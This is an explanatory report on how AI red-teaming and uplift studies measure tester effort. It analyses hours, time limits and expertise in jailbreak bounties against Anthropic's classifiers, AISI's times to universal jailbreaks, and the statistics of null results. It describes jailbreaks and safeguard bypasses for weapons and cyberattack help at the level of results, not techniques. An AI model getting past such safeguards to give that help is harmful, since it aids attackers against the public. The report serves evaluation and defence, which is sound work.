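# Person-hours, time limits and tester expertise in AI red-teaming and uplift studies

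## What do hours, time limits and credentials record?

AI companies test their most capable models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, and publish some of the results in documents called model cards or system cards. The concern is that a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or break into computer systems. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also run tests. The published reports often include a few facts about the testers, such as how many hours they worked, what time limit they had, and what degrees or jobs they held.

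Studies report hours, time limits and credentials partly because no better information exists. Outsiders cannot observe how hard a tester tried, and nobody can recruit a real attacker to see how far they would get. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 16 people who have run studies of how AI changes human performance. It found that researchers who want to model a malicious actor use students, professionals or subject experts instead, whose motives and constraints differ from an attacker's.

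### Red-teaming, jailbreaks, uplift studies and elicitation

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or give harmful help, in order to find and fix its weaknesses. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as organized testing that looks for "flaws and vulnerabilities", often under controlled conditions and with the developer's help. In practice, people use the word more loosely. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, complains that people call all AI testing red-teaming, when it is one phase of a longer process. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that the field has no agreed scope, structure or criteria for the practice, and that some of it may be for show. So "500 hours of red-teaming" could mean planned attacks on a product's defenses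 or many hours of unstructured testing.

Much red-teaming looks for jailbreaks, which are inputs or methods that get a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Those safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests and running separate monitors that catch harmful output before the user sees it. A universal jailbreak works across many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. This matters for serious misuse because a long and difficult project would require many answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports that the institute's testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had examined.

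An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it. In a typical design, researchers give one group a model and another group only the internet, then compare how many people in each group complete the steps of, for example, a laboratory protocol. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define the quantity that matters for safety as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm, beyond what conventional tools already allow. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues' interviewees discussed, 15 were randomized trials, and the samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Organizations also use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organization RAND uses it for any gain in human performance, AISI's usage concerns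 bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI sometimes uses it for differences between one model version and the next.

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools, further training or repeated attempts. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the target at the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but says there is no clear point at which to stop, because further improvement is always possible. AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around one leading model, and its score on a set of cybersecurity tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, though the model itself had not changed. Human effort therefore affects the result even when a computer runs and grades the test.

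### Breaking safeguards and measuring capability

In its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes two kinds of evaluation that people often blend in public discussion. "Maximal capability evaluations" try to find the most a model could help somebody do before its developer adds safeguards. Testers may retrain the model, connect it to other software, or use a helpful-only model, a version without the trained refusals. "Safeguard evaluations" test whether somebody can get past the protections once they are in place, and rely mainly on prompting.

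The Forum lists uplift studies separately, but for interpreting hours they belong with the capability tests. An uplift study can inadvertently test safeguards as well. If the model refuses some of the participants' questions, a poor result may reflect those refusals rather than the model's knowledge. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, therefore recommends that evaluators state whether safeguards were active in an uplift study.

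Time has a different role in each kind of test. In a safeguard test, it can be the result. AISI recorded, for example, that a universal jailbreak took an expert ten minutes on one system and over seven hours on another released six months later. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how to turn such a figure into an estimate of risk. The developer first estimates the risk in a world without the AI assistant, from how long an attack would take and how willing novices are to spend that time. The developer then estimates the risk with the assistant, adding the time that, according to the safeguard test, its users would lose looking for ways around the safeguards. The difference between the two estimates is the uplift.

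Those hours still depend partly on the tester. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts did. Its testers have also had advantages that attackers lack. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave AISI non-public details of its safeguards and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Work that took seven expert hours under favorable conditions might take someone else weeks, or they might never succeed.

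In an uplift study, hours are an input, like the dose in a drug trial, and the result is what people managed to do in that time. Many published totals for safeguard testing are also inputs. OpenAI, for example, reported "5000+ hours" across three campaigns without breaking the total down by person. Many hours can produce a small result, and a skilled tester may find in an afternoon something that others would not find in a month.

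### When a test finds nothing

If a tester gets past a safeguard, other people can repeat the attack to confirm that the weakness exists, regardless of the tester's qualifications or how long the attack took. The effort required still matters for judging how likely an attacker is to do the same.

A null result is much harder to interpret, because a safe system and a weak search can produce the same reported result. McCaslin and colleagues distinguish three explanations for a low score on a dangerous-capability test: the model is limited, the elicitation was limited, or the testers did not properly stress-test the safeguards that held the score down. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes treating all such results as lower bounds on capability, because techniques unknown to the testers could draw out more. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues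 interviewed pointed out that an uplift study has to pick a particular route to harm, and that finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on others.

In most kinds of safety engineering, use eventually shows whether a safeguard works. For AI, the decisive evidence would be a catastrophic misuse, and even a long period without one would prove little, since perhaps nobody capable had tried. Use does reveal smaller failures. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites a system with a reliably exploitable gap in its safeguards on bomb-making, which was discovered only after release, and concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Without a decisive event, anyone judging a null result has to rely on a description of who searched, for how long, and with what.

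### Person-hours, time limits and time on task

Descriptions of testing effort usually involve several similar quantities. Person-hours are the number of people multiplied by the average hours each worked. Time on task counts only the hours a person spent working on the problem itself. A time limit is the most time the study's designers allow a participant to spend. Days of access count how long a tester could have used the system, whether or not they did.

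An invented example shows how far these can come apart. A company announces "1,000 hours" of testing. That could mean 100 people for 10 hours each, or 5 people for 200 hours each, and the rest of the picture might look like this:

| | Large group | Small team |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 5 |
| Hours worked per person | 10 | 200 |
| Person-hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Time limit per person | 12 hours | 400 hours |
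| Time on task per person, without briefings and write-ups | 8 hours | 150 hours |
| Access to the system | 2 days | 10 weeks |

The company could truthfully describe the small team's work as "ten weeks", "up to 400 hours each" or "1,000 hours", and each would give a reader a different impression. It is also not obvious which group searched better. The large group had no chance if the weakness takes a good tester 60 hours of patient work to find, but 100 people are more likely to find it if that takes one odd idea that most people would never have. Much depends on the success rate per hour (statisticians call it the hazard rate), which is the chance that a tester who has not yet succeeded will do so in the next hour, and on whether that chance rises or falls as the same person keeps going.

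When a time limit stops participants before they finish, researchers learn that those people needed longer, but not how much longer. This loss of information is called the cut-off effect, or right-censoring in statistics. The study records a failure both for a participant who was a few minutes from success and for one who was nowhere close.

Published accounts often leave out basic figures. One of Paskov and colleagues' experts complained that it is very hard to tell from model cards what an uplift study involved: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" Developers withhold some details for security or commercial reasons, but the length of a session seems unlikely to help an attacker much. McCaslin and colleagues set a minimum requirement that reports comparing a model with human experts state how much time participants were given. For full credit, a report must also state how much time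 people actually spent on a typical question. Their example text gives a limit of 8 hours for the whole test and an average of 7.5 minutes per question.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends logging when participants start and finish, how much of that time is active or idle, how often they query the model and how many times they revise their work. It recommends this because a difference between two groups may come from effort rather than from what the model can do. People with an AI assistant may find the task more engaging and keep at it longer. In AISI's laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. This could mean that the model's advice was good, or that the most determined participants asked more questions and would have done better anyway.

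### Expertise, model skill and diligence

Descriptions of the testers have a similar problem, because "expert" can refer to at least two abilities. Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject under test, such as virology or exploit development (turning a software flaw into a working attack). Model skill is the ability to get good work out of an AI model. A virologist may have barely used a chatbot, and a skilled jailbreaker may be unable to tell a correct lab protocol from a plausible wrong one. AISI put together a team with both abilities for its biological safeguard tests on OpenAI's systems.

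Participants' skill at using AI models can change a study's conclusion. An expert from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice with AI tools would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use them. Practitioners told McCaslin and colleagues that participants often underuse the model, for instance because they do not know they can upload photographs of their experiments and ask what went wrong. Others rely on it too much and forget that they can also use the internet. The 2026 guidelines therefore recommend measuring domain expertise and AI literacy separately, before assigning participants to groups.

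Credentials, such as a doctorate, a job title or a record of past findings, are visible signs of expertise that readers can understand at once and, in principle, check. AISI grades its cybersecurity tasks partly by professional experience, with "apprentice" corresponding to one to three years and "expert" to at least ten. But credentials record what someone has done in the past, and they usually reflect domain expertise rather than skill with AI models.

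Diligence, the care and effort a tester applies, is separate from expertise and varies within one person from week to week. A doctorate shows that its holder once finished a long piece of research, but not whether they kept trying during the test after several approaches had failed. Hours are a closer measure, though they also include time when a tester is bored. Researchers can pay bonuses for good results or ask testers how hard they tried. In the sample report that McCaslin and colleagues wrote to illustrate their standard, 14 of 15 participants rate their own effort at 8 out of 10 or higher. These ratings are useful, but they are also roughly what one would expect paid participants to report.

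These reports are hard to interpret mostly because it is unclear whether short sessions understate the help a determined person could get from a model over months, and whether credentials can stand in for effort that nobody observed.

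## How many hours have people spent trying to break AI safeguards?

Published figures run from ten minutes to more than 10,000 hours. Most of the large totals come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It has repeatedly paid outsiders to attack its safeguards and reported how long they spent. The UK AI Security Institute instead reports how long its own experts took to break safeguards.

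### The first Constitutional Classifiers bounty

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how the hours were counted. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers, separate AI models that check users' messages and Claude's replies and block harmful ones. They then used the company HackerOne to run a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to report security flaws.

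The researchers invited 405 people from 800 applications, based on their available time, red-teaming experience and ethics. Another Claude model scored the applicants' written answers. The group included professors, professional red-teamers and keen newcomers, and most had some experience of jailbreaking. Many of those invited did little or nothing. The researchers counted 183 people as active, meaning that they made at least 15 queries and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times. Someone could do that well within an hour.

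The participants had to get answers to ten prohibited questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They knew how the system was built. An automated grader passed an answer if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as a helpful-only model typically gave. For most of the program, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it answered, and Anthropic paid $95,000 in total over about two months.

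None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six at the half-detail standard. When the researchers required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant's reports together answered six. One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but the researchers traced it to a programming error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. They did not count it against the classifiers, which is reasonable in a paper about classifiers, but an attacker could also have exploited the error.

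The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's public chat site. The hours therefore measure the resistance of a system that was far too strict to deploy.

### How the researchers estimated the hours

Participants did not record their hours, so the researchers estimated them from logs of when each person sent a query. They divided time into slices of equal length and counted a person as working during any slice in which they sent at least one query. Each person's estimate is the number of active slices multiplied by the slice length. For example, if slices last half an hour, starting on the hour, and somebody sends messages at 10:05, 10:20 and 11:40, they have two active slices, or one hour of work.

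The estimate depends heavily on the length of the time slice. Very short slices miss the time people spend reading and thinking between messages, while very long ones count breaks as work. To choose a length, the researchers surveyed participants partway through the program and got 69 responses. They paid $50 for each and told people that the payment did not depend on the hours they reported. They then picked the slice length that brought the log-based total for those respondents closest to the total they had reported. The overall scale of the estimate therefore comes from the survey, and the logs determine only each participant's share. If the respondents exaggerated, the published total is too high, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge.

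Their mean estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They built the interval by bootstrapping, redrawing the survey responses at random 100,000 times to see how far the estimate moved. To test the method, they repeatedly fitted the slice length to 45 respondents and predicted the total for the other 24. Ordinary bootstrap intervals were much too narrow, and covering the reported total nine times out of ten required an interval from about the 0.05th to the 99.95th percentile of the redrawn estimates. The "over 3,000" hours in the paper's abstract is near the bottom of the resulting range. Some participants may have used scripts, but excluding traffic that looked automated changed the mean by less than 150 hours.

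The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total, an average of about 26 hours each, or roughly three hours a week for two months. A few people probably worked far longer. Payouts averaged about $20 per estimated hour, but Anthropic paid for answers, not time, so many participants presumably earned little or nothing. Sharma and colleagues also note that participants were paid as soon as they reached half the detail, and might have found stronger attacks if they had had a reason to keep going.

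### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic invited anyone to try to break the safeguards on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post that accompanied the paper, gives the rules and results. The challenge lasted a week and had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. An automated grader showed participants whether an answer was detailed enough. There was no prize at first, but on the third day Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

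Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four entrants, one of them a team of two, passed them all on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged the team's method to be a universal jailbreak. It considered a second entrant's method borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions, and the other two not universal. Anthropic paid the four entrants a total of $55,000.

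Anthropic reports 339 participants and about 3,700 hours, counting only people who passed at least one question. The totals for everyone, given in a footnote, are 13,960 users and more than 10,000 estimated hours, or about three quarters of an hour each. The filter is sensible because Anthropic wanted to know how the system held up against people with some jailbreaking skill, and many visitors probably typed a few messages and left. But it also excludes anyone who worked for 20 hours without passing the first question, and those hours are relevant to how hard the system was to break. The challenge produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, or one in more than 10,000 if users who passed no questions are counted. Anthropic's post doesn't include how long the winning team spent.

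Participants in the public challenge found a universal jailbreak in fewer counted hours than the invited bounty participants had spent without finding one. This does not show that the public were better at jailbreaking, because they had eight questions to answer instead of ten, on a narrower subject, and could check their answers against the grader as they went. Bounty participants mostly got one round of feedback. Anthropic notes that a real attacker would have no grader and would have to test the instructions by following them. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated persistent users and patched weaknesses.

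### The next generation of classifiers

Anthropic later raised the top reward to $25,000, offered for a verified universal jailbreak of classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes the redesigned system that followed, which uses much less compute. In more than 1,700 total hours of red-teaming, no attack got all eight target questions answered in detail comparable to an undefended model's.

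That is a stricter definition of success than the half-detail rule that decided payouts in the first bounty, which makes it easier to report that nobody succeeded. But the new system was practical to use. Anthropic reports that it refused only 0.05% of harmless queries in a month on live traffic. For judging deployed products, 1,700 hours against that system may be more useful than 4,720 against a prototype that refused nearly half of its users' requests.

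Anthropic also counted the red-teamers' attempts. They made 198,000 and found one high-risk vulnerability, which the company reports as 0.005 per thousand queries. This rate depends on how testers work. If they had doubled their number of queries by sending near-identical messages in the same 1,700 hours and still found only that flaw, the rate would have halved, although the safeguards would be no stronger.

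### The UK institute's times to success

AISI's timings are especially useful because each measures how long it took to break a system's safeguards. The ten-minute and seven-hour figures come from tests on biological misuse against two leading systems, which AISI does not name. In the ten-minute test, the expert found and used a weakness that was already public, while the seven-hour test required a new jailbreak. AISI reports a roughly 40-fold increase in the time required.

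Part of that increase is the difference between looking up an attack and inventing one. Blocking publicly known attacks is real progress, because an unskilled person would try those. But if someone published the seven-hour attack and the developer failed to fix it, the next tester might need only a few minutes. Each time is also a single measurement, so another expert might have taken three hours on the second system, or thirty.

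The times also apply only to the subject tested. AISI found that one model took much more expert time to jailbreak for biological requests than for others, and that jailbreaks outside biology were often much easier to find. Some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. AISI suggests that protection varies because developers often build their extra monitoring for one category of misuse, and because categories with few legitimate uses are easier to block. A good result on biology is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would respond to other requests, such as for help with a cyberattack.

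The time it took to break one model's safeguards also may not hold for a more capable successor. Using attacks from a public competition, the institute found almost no relationship between a model's score on a standard capability test and its resistance to attack. It attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort developers put into them.

### Claude Fable 5 and the thousand hours

Most of the newer figures concern cybersecurity. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks "in over 1,000 hours of testing". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports more cautiously that the public bounty had received about 100,000 attempts by June 5, which the company believed corresponded to "on the order of 1,000 hours of effort". Anthropic seems to have estimated the hours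 from the number of attempts, and the launch announcement then presented this rough estimate as a minimum.

Such a conversion might come from rates calculated from the other exercises. The next-generation classifier tests averaged about 116 attempts per hour, and the 339 people counted in the public challenge averaged about 80 chat interactions per hour. A rate of 100 per hour is consistent with these, but it is still an assumption about how fast people worked. The same bounty would have taken 2,000 hours of work at 50 attempts per hour, but only 500 at 200 per hour.

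The participants in the public bounty also attacked an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than Fable 5. Opus 4.8 was fitted with the same classifier and a similar but not identical monitor of the model's internal activity. The bounty on Fable 5 itself was private and had received 2,000 submissions, none of which was a successful jailbreak. If each submission took as long as an attempt in the public bounty, they would total only about 20 hours of work, but a submission may not be equivalent to an attempt. Anthropic says that identity checks and the short duration kept the numbers down, and that it continued the private exercise with hourly pay, partly to keep people engaged with a hard task.

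Both groups tried to make the model carry out offensive cyber tasks such as exploiting a vulnerability or building ransomware. Anthropic chose tasks that somewhat older Claude models could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of ability. The public bounty produced no universal jailbreak, but it did produce two jailbreaks that each worked on one of the simpler tasks. Participants could not automate their attacks through Anthropic's programming interface or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. A determined attacker might be able to do both, so an hour spent in the contest was less productive than an hour outside it would be.

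Anthropic also hired specialist firms, which mostly tested the same kind of stand-in. Trajectory Labs got the model to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox, using an approach it had developed against an earlier version of the safeguards. Adapting that approach to the final version took five days. The firm then spent roughly five more days on a published attack technique without finding a universal jailbreak. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get the model to create ransomware, and failed.

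AISI's red-teamers tested the final safeguards of Fable 5 and, within a few hours, had a jailbreak that got the model to answer individual questions about offensive cyber work. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to finish a long one. AISI described these results as interim and said that these times do not measure the safeguards' relative robustness, partly because its staff had to adapt their methods to a new kind of test.

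Anthropic had said it expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". Such a commitment is useful because outsiders can check it. AISI's partial success in two to three days suggests that the margin may not be large, though the thousand hours of the public bounty, taken alone, make it look enormous.

### After the release

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who got past the safeguards and used Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that much weaker models could do the same, and classed the bypass as minor. It trained a new classifier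 anyway, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. On June 30, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak.

The Amazon finding is consistent with the bounty result, since a bypass this narrow might not have completed any of the bounty's tasks. But the absence of a universal jailbreak does not rule out narrower bypasses with serious consequences. The government restricted a major product because of this one, and Anthropic then withdrew the product from every user for over two weeks.

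Claims of success can also be wrong. Eduard Kovacs of the trade publication SecurityWeek reported a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5, which Anthropic disputed. The company said that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

In response to these events, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. A technique that took months of specialist work to find gets zero on that last factor, which can lower its overall severity rating.

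Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September, states in its summary that the company found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Anthropic describes such a jailbreak as universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that gives attackers substantial new help. A universal jailbreak that only a few experts could find might not qualify, so this is a weaker claim than finding no evidence of any universal jailbreak.

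The same card reports that Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and over 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 without finding a universal jailbreak. The firm submitted 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic judged that one involved only work that its policy allows. Of the other ten, six produced no working exploit, and four did, but a weaker AI model supplied the critical parts. For 10a Labs' work on Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports over 6,700 prompts, some of them automated, but gives no hours.

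OpenAI also measures some of its robustness testing by number of attempts. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which AI attackers hold extended conversations with the model and adjust to its replies. The model passes at a given number of attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. This shows how resistance falls as an attacker keeps trying, which a single total of hours cannot show. However, the test leaves out the classifiers and other protections that surround the model in normal use, so its results are not directly comparable with those of the bounties on Anthropic's complete systems.

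### Which figures are comparable?

The table lists the human exercises for which a time is available.

| Exercise | Reported effort | What kind of figure it is | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype classifiers, 183 active participants | About 4,720 hours (3,242 to 7,417) | Total from query logs, scaled to a survey | No universal jailbreak |
| Public challenge, 339 people who passed a level | About 3,700 hours (over 10,000 for all 13,960 users) | Estimated total | Four entrants passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak |
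| Next-generation classifiers | Over 1,700 hours | Cumulative total | One high-risk vulnerability, no universal jailbreak |
| AISI, earlier system, biology | 10 minutes | Time to success | Universal jailbreak, using a known weakness |
| AISI, later system, biology | Over 7 hours | Time to success | Universal jailbreak, newly developed |
| Public cyber bounty on Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's | On the order of 1,000 hours | Inferred from about 100,000 attempts | Two single-task jailbreaks, no universal one |
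| AISI, Fable 5 cyber safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Interim testing time | Answers to single questions, partial success on longer tasks |
| Trajectory Labs, safeguards like Fable 5's | Five days, then roughly five more | Days of work | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs, safeguards like Fable 5's | About 20 hours | Hours on one task | No success |
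| Trajectory Labs, Fable 5.1 | Roughly 74 hours | Hours across a set of tasks | No universal jailbreak, no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |

The most misleading comparison would be between the bounty totals and AISI's times, because the totals add up many overlapping searches. The first bounty's participants together spent more than 600 times as long as AISI's expert did on the later system, and still failed. But if each of the 183 active participants spent their first five hours on well-known attacks, that would account for over 900 hours, most of them repeating what somebody else had already tried. The average participant's 26 hours is a better figure to compare with AISI's seven, although AISI was attacking different systems with professional staff.

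The biology and cyber figures are not directly comparable either. In the early bounties, success meant getting answers to a fixed list of questions. In the Fable 5 tests, the model had to carry out a task, sometimes over many steps, and the safeguards had many chances to detect the attempt. AISI warned against comparing its Fable 5 times with those from its tests of other safeguards.

The meaning of "universal jailbreak" also varies between exercises. Sharma and colleagues define it as a method that works on the vast majority of queries in a field, though their test required it to work on all ten queries. In its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic asks for a technique that works regardless of the prompt. For Fable 5, the company meant one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks. In the public challenge, four entrants got every question answered, but Anthropic's staff judged that only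 one of them had a universal method.

Repeated tests by the same people are more informative. AISI's two biology results suggest that the best-defended systems became considerably harder to break in six months. Anthropic also gave Trajectory Labs the same tasks for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. If the ten days on the earlier safeguards were eight-hour days for one person, the firm spent about 80 hours on the first test and 74 on the second, which is close enough to compare. It got a Firefox exploit in the first test and no complete exploit from the model alone in the second. That points toward stronger safeguards, but Anthropic does not say how many people worked on either test, and Fable 5.1's rules permitted some work on finding vulnerabilities that the earlier safeguards blocked.

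## What does it mean when many hours of testing find nothing?

In the first Constitutional Classifiers bounty, people spent over 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. Someone planning a serious attack might be willing to spend 500 hours. The bounty involved six times as much work, but whether its result means that this person would almost certainly fail depends on how the chance of success changes as a person keeps working.

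### If every hour is worth the same

The simplest assumption is that each hour of work has the same small chance r of producing a universal jailbreak, no matter who does it or how many hours came before. The chance that T hours all fail is then e^(−rT). A long run of failures is unlikely if r is high, so it is evidence against high rates. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would produce T hours of failure less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rT) equal to 0.05 gives rT = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/T per hour.

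For 3,000 hours the bound is 0.001, or one success per thousand hours on average. At that rate, an attacker who works for 500 hours succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−0.5), which is 39%. Even on this convenient assumption, 3,000 hours of testing without a success do not rule out a chance that high.

The table applies the same calculation to other totals from the exercises described earlier, none of which produced a universal jailbreak.

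| Hours without a universal jailbreak | Upper bound on success rate per hour | Highest chance for a 100-hour attacker | Highest chance for a 500-hour attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (public cyber bounty) | 0.0030 | 26% | 78% |
| 1,700 (next-generation classifiers) | 0.0018 | 16% | 59% |
| 3,000 (prototype classifiers, low estimate) | 0.0010 | 10% | 39% |
| 4,720 (prototype classifiers, mean estimate) | 0.0006 | 6% | 27% |

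These are worst cases, and the true rate could be zero. After 3,000 hours of testing that found nothing, a reader who started by treating all rates as equally plausible would put a 500-hour attacker's chance of success at 500/3,500, or about 14%. Someone with other good reasons to trust the safeguards would estimate a lower chance. But getting the upper bound below 5% takes about 58 hours of testing without a success for every hour the attacker will spend, or about 29,000 hours for a 500-hour attacker.

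The percentages also describe a single attacker. If ten people each worked for 500 hours at a rate of 0.001 successes per hour, at least one of them would almost certainly succeed.

### If persistence pays off

Hours of testing are probably not interchangeable, because by the sixtieth hour a tester has learned how the safeguards respond and has ruled out many approaches. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) gives the example of an attacker who guesses passwords from a finite list and never repeats one. If the list has 1,000 entries, the first guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, but after 900 failures the next guess has a 1 in 100 chance. The failed guesses are useful information, which the attacker could even sell to somebody else.

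Suppose a person's success rate rises in proportion to the hours already spent, so that it is ten times as high at hour 100 as at hour 10. The chance of having succeeded by hour t is then 1 − e^(−(t/s)²), where s is the number of hours by which about 63% of people would have succeeded. Engineers use the same formula, a type of Weibull distribution, for parts that wear out.

If the 3,000 hours are divided equally among the bounty's 183 active participants, each gets 16.4 hours. The smallest value of s that passes the same 5% test is then about 128 hours. With that value, each participant had only a 1.6% chance of success in their 16.4 hours, and there was about a 5% chance that all 183 would fail. An attacker who spent 100 hours would have a 46% chance of success, compared with 10% under the constant rate. One who spent 500 hours would be almost certain to succeed.

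With the higher estimate of 4,720 hours, or about 26 hours per tester, the 100-hour attacker's chance falls to 22%, but the 500-hour attacker's stays above 99%.

The way the hours were divided matters as much as the total. Suppose six people had each worked for 500 hours, again making 3,000, and all had failed. With the same kind of rising rate, the highest chance of success would be only 2% for a 100-hour attacker. For a 500-hour attacker it would be 39%, the same as under the constant rate. The 39% holds however the rate changes, because six people have already made the full 500-hour attempt, but it assumes that the attacker is no better at the job than they were. Testing by 183 people for 16.4 hours each gives good direct evidence about what a person can do in 16.4 hours, but any estimate for a longer attempt is extrapolation.

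Real participants didn't all work equally long, which helps. If 173 of them had worked for 10 hours each and the other ten for 127 hours each, the total would still be 3,000, but the 100-hour attacker's highest chance would drop from 46% to 15%. Most of that improvement would come from the ten who worked longest. Sharma and colleagues have an estimate of each participant's hours, so they could do this calculation at least approximately, but a reader who has only the total cannot.

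### If the easy finds come early

The success rate could also fall over time because people try their best ideas first. Differences in skill among testers can make the average rate fall too, even if no individual's rate changes.

In a hypothetical group of 100 testers attacking a weaker system, ten have a 10% chance of success in any given hour, and the other 90 have a 0.1% chance. At the start, the average is about 1.1% per hour. After 20 hours, most of the skilled testers have succeeded and stopped, and the average among those still working is about 0.23%. After 50 hours it is 0.11%, because almost everyone left is unskilled. Each person's hourly chance has stayed the same throughout, but somebody who saw only the averages might conclude that the system gets harder to break the longer people work on it.

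If the success rate does fall as people spend more hours, a null result is more reassuring about long attacks. The next table compares three assumptions for 183 people who each fail after 16.4 hours. The falling rate in the table is proportional to one over the square root of the hours already spent.

| How the success rate changes | Highest chance for a 100-hour attacker | Highest chance for a 500-hour attacker |
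|---|---|---|
| Falls with hours spent | 4% | 9% |
| Stays constant | 10% | 39% |
| Rises in proportion to hours spent | 46% | Almost 100% |

All three are consistent with the same result, so researchers cannot tell from the test data which is right. They need to know when successes happened to learn how the rate changes, and this test had no successes.

The low estimates that assume a falling success rate apply only to an attacker drawn at random from people like the participants. With 183 people and no success, up to 1.6% of such people, or about 16 in a thousand, could still be able to break the safeguards within 16.4 hours. If the average rate falls only because testers differ, a skilled attacker's own chance of success doesn't decline over time. The number of people tested is therefore more informative than the number of hours they worked for finding out whether a rare, very able person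 exists.

### Evidence from computer break-ins

Littlewood and colleagues wanted measures of computer security like those engineers already had for reliability. An engineer can describe a machine by its average running time before a failure. But a computer system that nobody attacks could run indefinitely without a deliberate breach, so its running time is little evidence of its security. They therefore proposed measuring the attacker's effort, which could include working time, money, skill and preparation on a different system.

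Effort to breach then corresponds to time to failure. If R(e) is the probability that a system survives effort e, the hazard rate at e is the probability density of a breach at e divided by R(e). When effort is measured in hours, the hazard rate is the success rate per hour used above.

Littlewood and colleagues saw reasons why the rate could fall or rise. It would fall if attackers tried their most promising ideas first, and rise as they learned about the system. These effects might roughly cancel out, making a constant rate a reasonable approximation. Littlewood and colleagues also considered that R(e) might never reach zero, meaning that some attacks would fail however much effort went into them. They did not claim to know which of these possibilities was true, and called for experiments.

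They were also suspicious of a consequence of the constant rate. If attackers are independent and equally good, only their total effort matters, so 1,000 people who each try for an hour are as dangerous as one person who tries for 1,000 hours. They asked which way of dividing a given amount of effort among attackers would worry a system's owner most. The formulas above suggest that it is one person doing all the work if the rate rises, and a crowd of people who each do a little if it falls. Published totals for bounties mostly describe a crowd, whereas the usual worry about weapons is a few persistent people.

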